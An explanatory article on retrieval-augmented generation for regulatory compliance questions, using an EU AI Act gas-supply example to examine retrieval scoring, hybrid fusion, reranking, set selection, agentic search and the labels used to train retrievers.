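# Retrieval-augmented generation and the limits of its relevance scores for compliance questions

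## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what does a compliance question ask of it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question. The language model then writes an answer using that text. Developers use RAG when answers must be based on particular documents, such as a company's internal manuals or a body of law.

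The collection of documents is called the corpus. The documents are usually too long to search or quote whole, so developers cut them into passages, or chunks, of a few sentences to about a page. A retriever scores every passage against the question and returns the highest-scoring ones. In many systems, a slower model called a reranker then reads the question together with each of these passages and reorders them. Finally, a language model called the generator receives the question and the selected passages and writes the answer, often with citations to the text behind each statement.

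A working version is simple to build. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) built one to compare with specialised products that answer questions about the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act). They extracted the Act's text from the official document, split it into passages using the default settings of the software library LlamaIndex, and had the retriever fetch five passages per question. Their program then put those passages before the question in the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

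A language model without retrieval answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Its answers cannot draw on documents that are newer than its training data or were never public, and a reader cannot see where a statement came from. With retrieval, an operator can update the system by replacing a document, keep private files in a private corpus, and show the reader the passage behind a sentence. Showing the source passage matters most in legal work. Virgolin and colleagues regard an answer as useful only if the reader can trace it back to the law it is based on.

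Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a retriever to a generator with 400 million parameters. The retriever searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a language model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval. They also showed that replacing the Wikipedia index updates what the system can answer. Most of their question-answering tests called for a short fact, so they differ from compliance questions.

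### How a compliance question differs from trivia

A compliance question is a question about what a set of rules requires, permits or forbids in a given situation. The answer depends on provisions, which are the numbered units of a law or rulebook, such as articles, paragraphs or points in an annex.

By comparison, many pages contain the answer to a trivia question such as "Which country was the first to host the football World Cup twice?" (Mexico, in 1986). No clause in another document can change that answer, so a search needs to find only one good page.

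*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) defines the compliance task as retrieving every governing article and setting out what follows from each. The search can stop only when it has found all of them, whereas an ordinary multi-step search can stop when it reaches the final name or date. The test questions concern Korean rules on publicly funded research, which have five levels of authority: acts, enforcement decrees, enforcement rules, administrative notices and a practitioners' manual. A single answer may have to combine an obligation from an act with conditions from a decree and a numerical threshold from a notice. The manual may well explain the matter most clearly, even though it has the least authority.

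Complete retrieval matters more when a rule has exceptions, because one clause can reverse the answer. If a system retrieves the general rule without its exception, its answer can be fluent, properly cited and wrong. People also tend to leave out of their questions the fact that determines whether an exception applies. Ju and Lee therefore want a system to find every conditional branch and exception that might apply, including those not suggested by the question's wording.

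The correct answer to a compliance question also depends on the date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Virgolin and colleagues had based their 110 test questions on the law as it stood on 1 May. One of the questions is when Article 10(5) allows a provider to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The amendment replaced Article 10(5) with a broader version in a new Article 4a, so an answer that cites Article 10(5) as current law became wrong on 27 July.

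Sometimes the right answer is that no rule applies. Another question in the same set is whether a firm must keep logs if it uses a powerful language model to check whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email. The expected answer treats this use as clearly outside the Act's high-risk class, to which the logging duty applies. Someone can reach that legal conclusion only by checking the rules that might have applied. A failed search looks much the same from the outside, since it also finds no passage imposing the duty, but it doesn't establish that no rule applies. In the first RAG experiments, Lewis and colleagues trained models to label claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information to decide. The models labelled 72.5% of claims correctly on that task and 89.5% on a version without the third label.

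### The gas-supply question

One question from the AI Act set combines most of these difficulties. A local government has a private contractor run the region's gas supply. The contractor licenses a vendor's AI system, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on local data, and puts it into service under its own brand. Which parts of the Act should the contractor read to classify the system and itself? Does it have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, an analysis of whom the system might harm and how?

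The Act distributes duties by role. In the definitions, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July changes marked, a provider develops a system or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Virgolin and colleagues rate the question hard, and it is among those where the systems they tested most often missed an expected reference. They expect six:

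| Provision | Content | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) | Uses listed in Annex III count as high-risk | Leads from the facts to Annex III |
| Annex III, point 2 | Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Brings a gas-supply system within reach of the high-risk class |
| Article 25(1) | Whoever puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider | Gives the contractor the provider's role |
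| Article 16 | Duties of providers | What the contractor owes as provider |
| Article 26 | Duties of deployers | What the contractor owes as the system's user |
| Article 27(1) | Impact assessment for certain deployers, except for uses under Annex III, point 2 | Decides the last part of the question |

For now, the contractor can get only a conditional answer on whether the system is high-risk. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that an AI system in this area is high-risk if it serves as a safety component, and the question omits what the contractor's system does. On the European Commission's help site, the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system as an example of a high-risk system. It excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, since the existing safety systems work independently of it. The page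 refers to draft guidelines for the general conditions, so what counts as high-risk may still change.

The contractor's own role is easier to determine if the system is high-risk. Under Article 25(1), which DATUREX's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, anyone who puts their own name on such a system becomes its provider. Fine-tuning could also make the contractor a provider, but only if it is a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. It is unclear from the facts whether local fine-tuning meets that definition, but the branding already makes the contractor a provider. The contractor also operates the system, so it is a deployer as well, and Article 26 applies alongside Article 16.

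Article 27(1), as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, requires the impact assessment from public bodies and "private entities providing public services" that deploy high-risk systems. The same sentence exempts systems for use "in the area listed in point 2 of Annex III", which includes gas supply. The contractor is a private entity providing public services, but because of this exemption it does not have to carry out the assessment. A reader who missed the exemption would conclude that it did.

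The word "gas" does not appear in Article 27. Someone who has only that article can see that there is an exception but not what it covers. Annex III alone gives a reader no reason to connect it with impact assessments.

The answer is still "no" even though the system's classification is unsettled. If the system is not a safety component, it is not high-risk under point 2, and Article 27(1) covers only high-risk systems. The answer's weak spot is the assumption that the system helps to run the gas supply. If the contractor used it to assess customers' creditworthiness, point 5(b) of Annex III would apply instead, and the assessment would be compulsory.

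The July 2026 amendment changed the text around the six provisions but not their own wording. The European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14), so that a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to avert or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, and Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A contractor classifying its system today needs these paragraphs, but the list of six follows the law as it stood in May and does not include them.

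The amendment also postponed the start of the rules on high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so in December 2026 none of the duties in the table binds the contractor yet. The AI Act Service Desk's copy of Article 27 still shows paragraphs 4 and 5 as they read before July, and a developer who built a corpus from that page would index superseded law under an official heading.

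The list of six expected references is partly a matter of judgment. One author wrote the expected references and a second reviewed them, but another lawyer might add the definitions in Article 3, or Article 6(3), which takes some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class when they pose no significant risk. Ju and Lee tried to reduce this kind of discretion by deriving their reference sets from fixed rules, and an audit still had to correct misattributed clauses in 38% of the items. A compliance answer should aim to cover every governing provision, even though it is not always clear which provisions those are. The example also requires more references than most. Among the AI Act questions with expected references, Virgolin and colleagues list an average of 1.10 references for the easy ones and 1.76 for the hard ones, so one well-chosen provision is enough for many compliance questions.

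### On the topic, useful, sufficient

People who call a passage "relevant" may mean that it is on the topic of the question, that it helps to answer the question, or that the retrieved passages together are enough for an answer. These three judgments differ for the gas-supply question.

Article 27(3) obliges a deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its impact assessment. This provision is on topic for a question about impact assessments and shares much of its vocabulary, but it does not help decide whether the contractor owes an assessment. Ju and Lee deliberately included similar distractors in their corpus, three documents that share wording with the governing rules but are legally out of scope.

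Annex III, point 2, is the reverse case. It doesn't mention fundamental rights or assessments, so a person judging it by topic alone might discard it, but the last part of the question can't be answered without it. Lewis and colleagues noticed a milder form of this in their trivia tests, where passages that contained only clues to the answer could still help the generator produce it. A passage's usefulness can also depend on which other passages are retrieved with it. Point 2 helps with the impact assessment only when Article 27(1) is there as well.

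Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages. Article 27(1) and Annex III, point 2, are enough to answer the question about the impact assessment, as long as the system is for running the gas supply, but the question about the contractor's role needs Article 25(1). If a retriever returns five of the six provisions and misses the annex, all five are on topic and useful, but the generator has no text from which to tell whether the exception covers gas. Checking the five one by one would not reveal that the annex is missing.

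A correct answer does not prove that the retrieved evidence was sufficient. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer to a Natural Questions question, the system that Lewis and colleagues built still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using knowledge stored in its parameters. That is useful for trivia, but a compliance officer would receive a true statement with citations that do not support it, and could not tell it from a false statement with equally plausible-looking citations.

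## How does a pipeline choose the passages it answers from?

The gas-supply question needs six provisions from a law split into hundreds of passages. The generator receives only the passages that earlier steps pass on, and if one step drops a provision, later steps normally don't restore it.

In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) built a retriever in stages and measured the effect of each stage. It searches 40 documents, containing 13,705 passages, from the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulations. The questions ask what regulated firms must do.

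### Splitting the documents

Most developers split text by length. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026), a paper on a compliance assistant for the drug company Roche, describes the usual method. A program cuts a document at its strongest breaks, such as the ends of paragraphs, then cuts any piece that is still too long at weaker breaks until every piece fits the length limit. Neighbouring pieces often overlap a little, so a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.

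Developers usually set the limit on passage length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. In *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026) used passages of 500 to 800 tokens at the Canadian electricity company Ontario Power Generation. They tagged each passage with its exhibit number and the year of the case so that a search could stay within one regulatory filing.

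Some developers make each provision a passage instead, as in the Abu Dhabi corpus. For a test on Greek law, *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) indexed 6,308 whole articles, which average 108 words but run to 3,778. A very long article puts many rules in one passage, while a very short provision can be separated from the text needed to understand it. For example, Annex III, point 2, of the AI Act lists kinds of infrastructure, but a reader needs Article 6(2) to know that the listed uses count as high-risk.

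Yang and colleagues tried to repair such breaks with a program that merges pieces whose meanings are similar enough, even when other text stands between them, such as a definition and its clarification in an appendix. That might not help with the gas-supply question, because Article 27 and Annex III, point 2, have different subjects and only a cross-reference connects them.

### Scoring by shared words

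The older of the two common scoring methods is BM25, which counts the words that a question and a passage share and gives rare words more weight. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give the formula as

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

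The sum runs over every word *t* that occurs in both the question *q* and the passage *d*. *N* is the number of passages in the corpus and *n* is the number that contain *t*, so the logarithm is large for rare words. *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in *d*, |*d*| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length. The developer sets *k*₁, usually between 1.2 and 2.0, and *b*, usually between 0.5 and 0.8.

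Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages, of which 4 contain "gas" and 300 contain "system". With *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, one occurrence of "gas" adds 5.40 to the score of a passage of average length, and one occurrence of "system" adds 0.85. A second "gas" raises the word's contribution to only 7.43, because each repetition adds less. In a passage of twice the average length, a single "gas" adds 3.83.

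The total has no unit and no fixed maximum. It tends to grow with the number of words in the question, so a score of 12 may mean a strong match for a short question and a weak one for a long question. BM25 also counts only words that appear in both the question and the passage. If a question mentions a "power company", a passage about an "electricity undertaking" gets no credit for those words.

### Scoring by meaning

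Dense retrieval addresses that weakness. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training places texts with related meanings close together. The retriever then compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **d** by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

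The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions matter. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. A cosine of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the passage is relevant, and two embedding models can give quite different values for the same pair of texts.

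The method is fast because the model can process the whole corpus in advance and only has to compute a new vector for the question. But a single vector has to represent everything in a passage, so two provisions that differ in one rule number or one defined term can end up with almost the same vector.

### Combining the two scores

Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results, which developers call hybrid retrieval. BM25 scores and cosines have different ranges, so a program has to rescale them before adding them. Deußer and colleagues divide each score by the highest score of its kind for that question and take a weighted sum:

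$$s_{\text{hybrid}}=\alpha\,\frac{s_{\text{dense}}}{\max s_{\text{dense}}}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{s_{\text{BM25}}}{\max s_{\text{BM25}}}$$

They set α to 0.8, which gives the cosine four times the weight of BM25. Another common way to rescale, min-max normalisation, replaces each score *s* with (*s* − *m*)/(*M* − *m*), where *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest scores among the candidates for that question. With either way of rescaling, the passage that scores highest on each measure gets a 1 for that measure, even if it is a poor match.

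The other common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the places in the two lists:

$$s_{\text{RRF}}=\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{dense}}}+\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{BM25}}}$$

The constant 60 is a convention. It keeps a first place in one list from outweighing everything else.

Some invented numbers for the gas-supply question show the difference. Article 27(3), the duty to notify the authority, has the highest cosine at 0.80 and a BM25 score of 5. Annex III, point 2, has a cosine of 0.72 and the highest BM25 score at 20. The weighted sum gives the article 0.85 and the annex 0.92. If the article ranks eighth by BM25 and the annex fifth by cosine, reciprocal rank fusion also puts the annex ahead, by 0.0318 to 0.0311. If the article's BM25 score then rises to 19 but it stays in eighth place, its weighted sum becomes 0.99 and it overtakes the annex. The reciprocal rank fusion scores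 stay the same because they depend only on rank.

In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) regard this loss of information as a flaw in rank fusion. They compared the methods on nine public datasets, and the weighted sum did better on both the kinds of text the embedding model had trained on and unfamiliar kinds. Earlier work had come to the opposite conclusion. They also found that a handful of questions with known answers is enough to set α, and a compliance team could write those questions in an afternoon. Without such questions, rank fusion has the advantage of working with the raw lists.

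### The Abu Dhabi retriever, stage by stage

Deußer and colleagues started from LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text. It handles legal vocabulary, but nobody had trained it to place a question's vector near the vector of the passage that answers it.

The first stage, entailment tuning, trains the model to recognise when a passage supports a claim. Rules turn each training question into a statement; a question that begins with "who", for example, becomes a statement about the responsible person or firm. The program joins the passage and the statement with the words "entails that" and hides about 80% of the statement. The model has to restore the hidden words, and with so little of the statement left, it can do so only by using the passage.

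Contrastive tuning then adjusts the vectors directly. Each training batch contains 16 questions and their matching passages. The model learns to place each question closer to its own passage than to the other 15, which are all treated as wrong. In the last stage, Deußer and colleagues added BM25 through the weighted sum.

They measured recall at 10, the share of the needed passages that appear among the first ten results. They also measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a search 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

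| Retriever | Recall at 10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT, unchanged | 0.256 | 0.158 |
| After entailment tuning | 0.495 | 0.322 |
| After contrastive tuning | 0.732 | 0.518 |
| After adding BM25 | 0.774 | 0.594 |
| BM25 alone | 0.678 | 0.504 |
| E5-large-v2, a general embedding model | 0.758 | 0.595 |

On the Abu Dhabi rules, contrastive tuning and entailment tuning produced similar gains. On a second corpus, of Australian legal questions, entailment tuning alone raised recall from 0.190 to 0.726. Deußer and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of questions in each corpus. The Australian questions name a case or a legal instrument, and one passage is enough to answer each of them. For the Abu Dhabi questions, several provisions may affect what a firm must do, and their wording is often similar, so the model has to learn to tell them apart.

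Adding BM25 raised recall by 5.7% and mean reciprocal rank by 14.7%, both in relative terms, so it mostly moved up passages that the vector search had already found.

The lead over E5-large-v2 is small and depends on BM25. Without BM25, the tuned model scores 0.732 and E5 scores 0.758. Deußer and colleagues did not test E5 with BM25, so their results don't show whether a firm gains more from training its own model or from adding word matching to a ready-made one. The figures also come from the validation questions, which they had used to decide how long to run the contrastive tuning. Their model is about a third the size of E5, which matters to a firm that has to run everything on its own computers.

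A recall of 0.774 is also less reassuring than it looks for a compliance question that needs several passages. The test has 3,733 question-passage pairs for 3,191 questions, so most questions need only one passage. If a retriever found each of the six gas-supply provisions with a probability of 0.774, independently of the others, it would find all six about one time in five.

### Why word matching holds up in regulation

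BM25 is not trained on financial rules, yet on the Abu Dhabi questions it comes within about four percentage points of two widely used embedding models, BGE-M3 and BGE-base. Regulators define a term once and then repeat it exactly, and they refer to other rules by number. A question about a "Recognised Body" or "Rule 5.2" therefore contains a string that only a few passages share. BM25 gives such a string a very high weight, while an embedding model may give it little weight.

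Other legal texts show the same pattern. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the methods on judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, which reuse set phrases. In 359 cases BM25 found everything and OpenAI's embedding model Ada-v2 found nothing, although an embedding model trained further on such judgments beat BM25. On Chinese court cases, *When Rules Learn* (2026) reports that two embedding models trained on legal text were competitive with BM25 when the search could return 1,000 candidates, but clearly worse when it could return only a few, as in a pipeline that passes on five or ten passages. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), the final answers were almost equally accurate on average with BM25 (37.1%) and a small embedding model (36.8%).

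BM25's advantage disappears when people describe their situation in everyday words. Beta and colleagues tested retrieval on 283 questions from the Greek bar examination, each with the facts of a case. In one, a pharmacist refuses medicine to a man having a heart attack, but the relevant articles of law refer to homicide and omission. BM25 had a recall at 10 of 0.16, compared with 0.48 for Google's embedding model Gemini-001.

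The Abu Dhabi test probably overstates BM25's performance, since its questions were generated from the passages and are likely to share their wording. Employees who ask a compliance department for advice often write more like the Greek examiners. Lawyers may instead type keywords into a system designed for full sentences. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that, in a search tool for public defenders, keyword-style searches had the highest rate of unhelpful results, at 38%. There is good reason to keep both kinds of search in a system that serves both groups.

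### Reading the question and the passage together

BM25 and cosine similarity are fast because they compare summaries of texts, either word counts or vectors. The usual kind of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the full text of the question and one passage as a single input, so that the model can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage. Its final layer turns the result into one number:

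$$s(q,d)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{q,d}+c$$

Here **h** is the vector the model computes for the pair, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *c*. The score can be any number, positive or negative. A higher score ranks the passage higher for this question, but the formula gives the score's size no other meaning. In principle, a cross-encoder can detect that a passage applies only to public bodies, or that "except" reverses a rule.

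A reranker must run once for every candidate, so developers use it only on the best results of the first search. At Roche, the vector search alone typically took 15 milliseconds. With reranking, the median time was 110 milliseconds for 3 candidates and 421 milliseconds for 15.

Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, tested how reranking affects answers drawn from policy documents of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their basic system gave the generator the three passages with the highest cosine similarity to the question. The other system retrieved the top ten by the same measure, then used a cross-encoder to select three. They scored each answer for faithfulness, which is how far the retrieved text supports it, and for relevance to the question.

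On a question about laws on reporting infectious diseases, the basic system scored zero for both faithfulness and relevance. With reranking, the scores rose to 0.80 and 0.67. The cross-encoder could choose only from the top ten results of the same vector search, so the useful text was presumably ranked between fourth and tenth.

The overall result is much weaker than this case suggests. Maharjan and Yadav report that reranking raised average faithfulness from 0.621 to 0.797, but their scores for the individual questions average 0.70. They seem to have swapped this figure with the basic system's average relevance, which they report as 0.70 but is actually 0.797. With the correction, relevance hardly changed. The test had only ten questions. Faithfulness rose on four, fell on three and stayed the same on three. Without the question on infectious diseases, the two systems have the same average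 faithfulness, 0.69.

Yang and colleagues ran a larger test, with 967 questions that GPT-4 wrote from Roche's documents. With ordinary splitting and ten passages, a reranker trained on the company's material raised faithfulness from 0.870 to 0.908. Some of their other figures are hard to explain. Without reranking, the search found the right file for 69% of questions with three passages but only 60% with fifteen, although a longer list from the same search must include every file in the shorter one. Reranking probably helps on average, but neither study gives a reliable estimate of how much.

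### Choosing a set of passages

After reranking, most pipelines keep the first *k* passages and discard the rest. *Covering the Unseen* (Zhang, Jia and Zhu, 2026) argues that this cut causes many failures that people blame on the search. Its example is the question of who was vice president under the president who signed the Voting Rights Act. An answer needs one passage to identify Lyndon Johnson and another to identify Hubert Humphrey. If the pipeline keeps five passages, ones about the signing can take all five places because they are closer to the question, and the passage about Humphrey is discarded.

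Under certain conditions, a method that ranks passages by their cosine with the question will provably miss one part of a two-part question. Suppose that at least *k* candidates deal with the first part, and that all of them have a higher cosine with the question than any candidate for the second part. A method that selects *k* passages by cosine, or by any score that rises with it, then takes them all from the first group. A larger embedding model does not help as long as the two groups stay separated in this way. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this strict condition, so the practical issue is how often real questions come close to meeting it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two Wikipedia passages, the five passages with the highest cosine covered both parts only 38.6% of the time.

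Their alternative, GeoRAG, chooses passages as a set. The vector search first fetches 200 candidates. A small language model writes 20 sub-questions, and the program keeps the 10 that differ most from one another. It gives less weight to sub-questions that have drifted off the subject or repeat others. Each candidate *cᵢ* then receives a weight *pᵢ*, which is high if the candidate fits both the original question and the sub-questions. The aim is to find the set *S* of five passages with the highest value of

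$$F(S)=\sum_i p_i\,\max_{s\in S}\,\text{sim}(c_i,s)$$

The formula matches each candidate with the most similar passage in the chosen set, and a set scores well if every important candidate has a close match. Once the set includes a passage about the signing of the Act, a second one adds almost nothing, so a passage about Humphrey becomes the better choice. The program adds passages one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. For this formula, that procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. Zhang and colleagues recommend a smoothed approximation, which loses the guarantee but gave slightly better answers.

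GeoRAG covered both parts of the HotpotQA questions 74.7% of the time. Across six sets of questions, it raised the average share of correct answers to 54.7%, from 47.2% with the plain top five passages. A cross-encoder reached 52.1% from the same candidates. On HotpotQA, three passages chosen by GeoRAG led to more correct answers than the ten with the highest cosine similarity (40.0% against 36.2%), so choosing better passages helped more than adding passages. GeoRAG barely helped with checking single claims, where one passage is usually enough.

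The main tests used a reduced version of Wikipedia that was sure to contain the needed passages. When Zhang and colleagues searched all 21 million passages, the 200 candidates included the needed evidence less often, and both methods were less accurate on HotpotQA. GeoRAG still had the higher accuracy, at 35.6% compared with 27.9% for the other method.

None of these questions concerns regulation, but the gas-supply question has the same structure. Passages about impact assessments could easily fill the selection and leave out Annex III. Whether GeoRAG would include the annex depends on the sub-questions, which the model writes before it receives any legal text. It might well write one about who must carry out an impact assessment. It is unlikely to write one about whether gas supply is exempt, because the exemption appears only in Article 27(1).

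### Building the prompt

Finally, the program puts the chosen passages into a prompt with the question and some instructions. Maharjan and Yadav told the generator to use only the three passages. Deußer and colleagues filtered out passages with low scores, passed on up to ten of the rest, and asked for every obligation in them. The first system at Ontario Power Generation sent much more text, typically 15,000 to 25,000 tokens.

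Adding text to the prompt makes it more likely to include a provision that would otherwise be missing, but it also costs more and makes the important sentences harder for the model to pick out. De Costa and colleagues describe this tradeoff with the ratio *R*/*B*, where *R* is the number of relevant tokens and *B* is the total number of tokens in the prompt. If 2,000 of 20,000 tokens are relevant, the ratio is 0.1. When the first search missed something, their system could only raise *k*, the number of passages retrieved, which usually lowered the ratio further. The same question always produced the same passages, and the generator could not retrieve others.

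### Searching more than once

Ontario Power Generation then gave the language model access to the search index. In such an agentic system, the model writes a search, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Each search returns about five passages, and the model can limit it to a particular exhibit or year. If one document looks promising, a second model can read all of it. De Costa and colleagues state the condition for this as

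$$\Delta U>\lambda_T\,\Delta T+\lambda_C\,\Delta C$$

The expected gain in evidence, Δ*U*, has to exceed the extra time Δ*T* and the extra cost Δ*C*, each multiplied by a weight. This is difficult to apply because a person or model has to estimate a document's value before reading it. The latest version also plans its work in advance, and it usually takes 10 to 20 minutes on complex tasks and occasionally an hour.

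Repeated search suits rules that refer to one another. A model that reads Article 27(1) and finds an exemption for "point 2 of Annex III" can search for that point next, even though the original question didn't mention it.

Searching repeatedly can also make up for a weak scoring method. Beta and colleagues had one language model write keywords for BM25 and review the articles that came back, for up to ten rounds. Recall at 10 on the Greek questions rose from 0.16 to 0.30 when the model rewrote the question once, and to 0.52 with the full ten rounds, which is level with or slightly above the 0.48 of Gemini-001 in a single search. Among the first 100 results, Gemini-001 still found more of the needed articles (0.77 against 0.67). *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) reports that, when answering questions, agents with simple keyword tools reached over 90% of the performance of RAG systems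 with vector search.

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA compared an agent with an ordinary search that used the same embedding models. They scored the results with nDCG, which rewards a ranking for placing the most relevant documents first and gives a perfect order 100 points. The agent scored 4.9 points higher than the ordinary search on business documents and 12.5 points higher on questions that need reasoning to connect them with the right text. It took 107 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary search, and read about 764,000 tokens. A compliance officer with one difficult question can wait two minutes, but the agent is probably impractical for a bank that wants to check thousands of transactions a day.

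The agent still depends on the scores described above, because each of its searches returns the *k* passages with the highest cosine. Its final list must also contain exactly *k* documents. If it submits fewer, the program returns an error and prompts it to try again.

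## Why does relevance become a yes-or-no matter?

BM25, cosine similarity and rerankers all score passages on a continuous scale. Relevance becomes a yes-or-no matter through the labels used to train a retriever, the loss function that uses those labels, the metrics developers use to test the retriever, and the cutoff that determines which passages enter the prompt.

### Where the labels come from

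Many retrievers learn from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of about a million questions that people typed into Bing. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) describe the labelling in *MS MARCO*. Bing fetched about ten passages for each question. An editor wrote an answer from them and ticked the passages used, but did not have to tick every passage that contained the answer. To make a dataset for ranking, the team pooled all 8.8 million passages and took the ticks as relevance labels, but warned that these labels were incomplete.

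Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) point out in *RocketQA* that the average question has only 1.1 ticked passages. Training usually treats all the others as irrelevant, although an editor saw only about nine of them and nobody looked at the remaining millions.

The Abu Dhabi questions come from ObliQA, a dataset that Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *RegNLP in Action*. They started with passages from the rulebooks and asked GPT-4 to write a realistic question that each passage answers. For broader questions, they gave it a random group of rules on one topic. A small language model then compared each source passage with the finished question, and the team removed passages that seemed to contradict the question. The remaining passages are the "gold" passages, which a retriever is supposed to find.

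Of the 27,869 questions in ObliQA, 21,187 have a single gold passage. GPT-4 wrote 19,881 questions from two or more passages, but 13,199 of them, about two thirds, ended up with only one gold passage. The procedure does not include searching the other rules for provisions that bear on the question. A gold passage is therefore one that the question came from, and an exception elsewhere in the rulebooks has no label.

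### What the training formula does with them

The contrastive loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For one question, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, give it as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-}}$$

Here *s*⁺ is the score of the gold passage, called the positive, and each *s*ⱼ⁻ is the score of another passage in the batch, called a negative. The fraction is the gold passage's share of the total. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1.

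Suppose the training data contains the question of whether the gas contractor needs an impact assessment, with Article 27(1) as the gold passage. The batch also contains Annex III, point 2, which decides the answer; Article 27(3), which is on topic but does not help; and Article 50, which is about telling people they are dealing with an AI system. Let the four passages have scores of 2, 1, 1 and −1, in that order. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 0.37, and they sum to 13.19. The gold passage's share of that total is 0.56, which gives a loss of 0.58.

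The derivative of the loss shows how hard training pushes on each score. Training pushes the gold passage's score up by 1 minus its share, or 0.44, and pushes every other passage's score down by that passage's share. The scores of the annex and Article 27(3) are both pushed down by 0.21, although one is essential and the other useless. Article 50's score is pushed down by only 0.03 because it is already low. If the annex and Article 50 swapped scores, the loss would still be 0.58, so this loss does not train the model to rank the annex above a provision on a different subject.

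Training a real model adjusts weights that all questions share, not a separate score for each pair of texts, and the annex may be the gold passage for another question. A trained retriever can therefore still rank partly relevant passages above irrelevant ones, although this training example makes that less likely.

### How often the labels are wrong

Few of the passages that end up in a batch by chance are relevant to the question. The risk of including a relevant one grows when developers add hard negatives, which are unmarked passages that an existing search ranks near the top. These give the model practice with difficult cases, but some are false negatives, relevant passages that nobody marked.

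Qu and colleagues checked by hand the top-ranked passages in MS MARCO that were not marked relevant and found that 70% were relevant. Their retriever had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.260 when trained with unfiltered hard negatives, compared with 0.324 without hard negatives. They then kept only the hard negatives that a cross-encoder scored as irrelevant with high confidence.

More recent work uses language models to check the labels. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini screen the hard negatives and GPT-4o make the final decision. They report that 67% of the MS MARCO training examples contained at least one false negative, although they also give the figure as 56%. In HotpotQA it was about 6%. Some MS MARCO questions, such as one on the meaning of yin and yang, are so vague that many pages answer them.

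These rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o's decisions agreed with human assessors' at only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to open models. Of up to ten hard negatives per question, the largest model moved an average of 1.6 to the positives and removed another 2.2 as borderline. A smaller model from the same family changed seven of the ten, and a retriever trained on its corrections did worse than one trained on the original labels.

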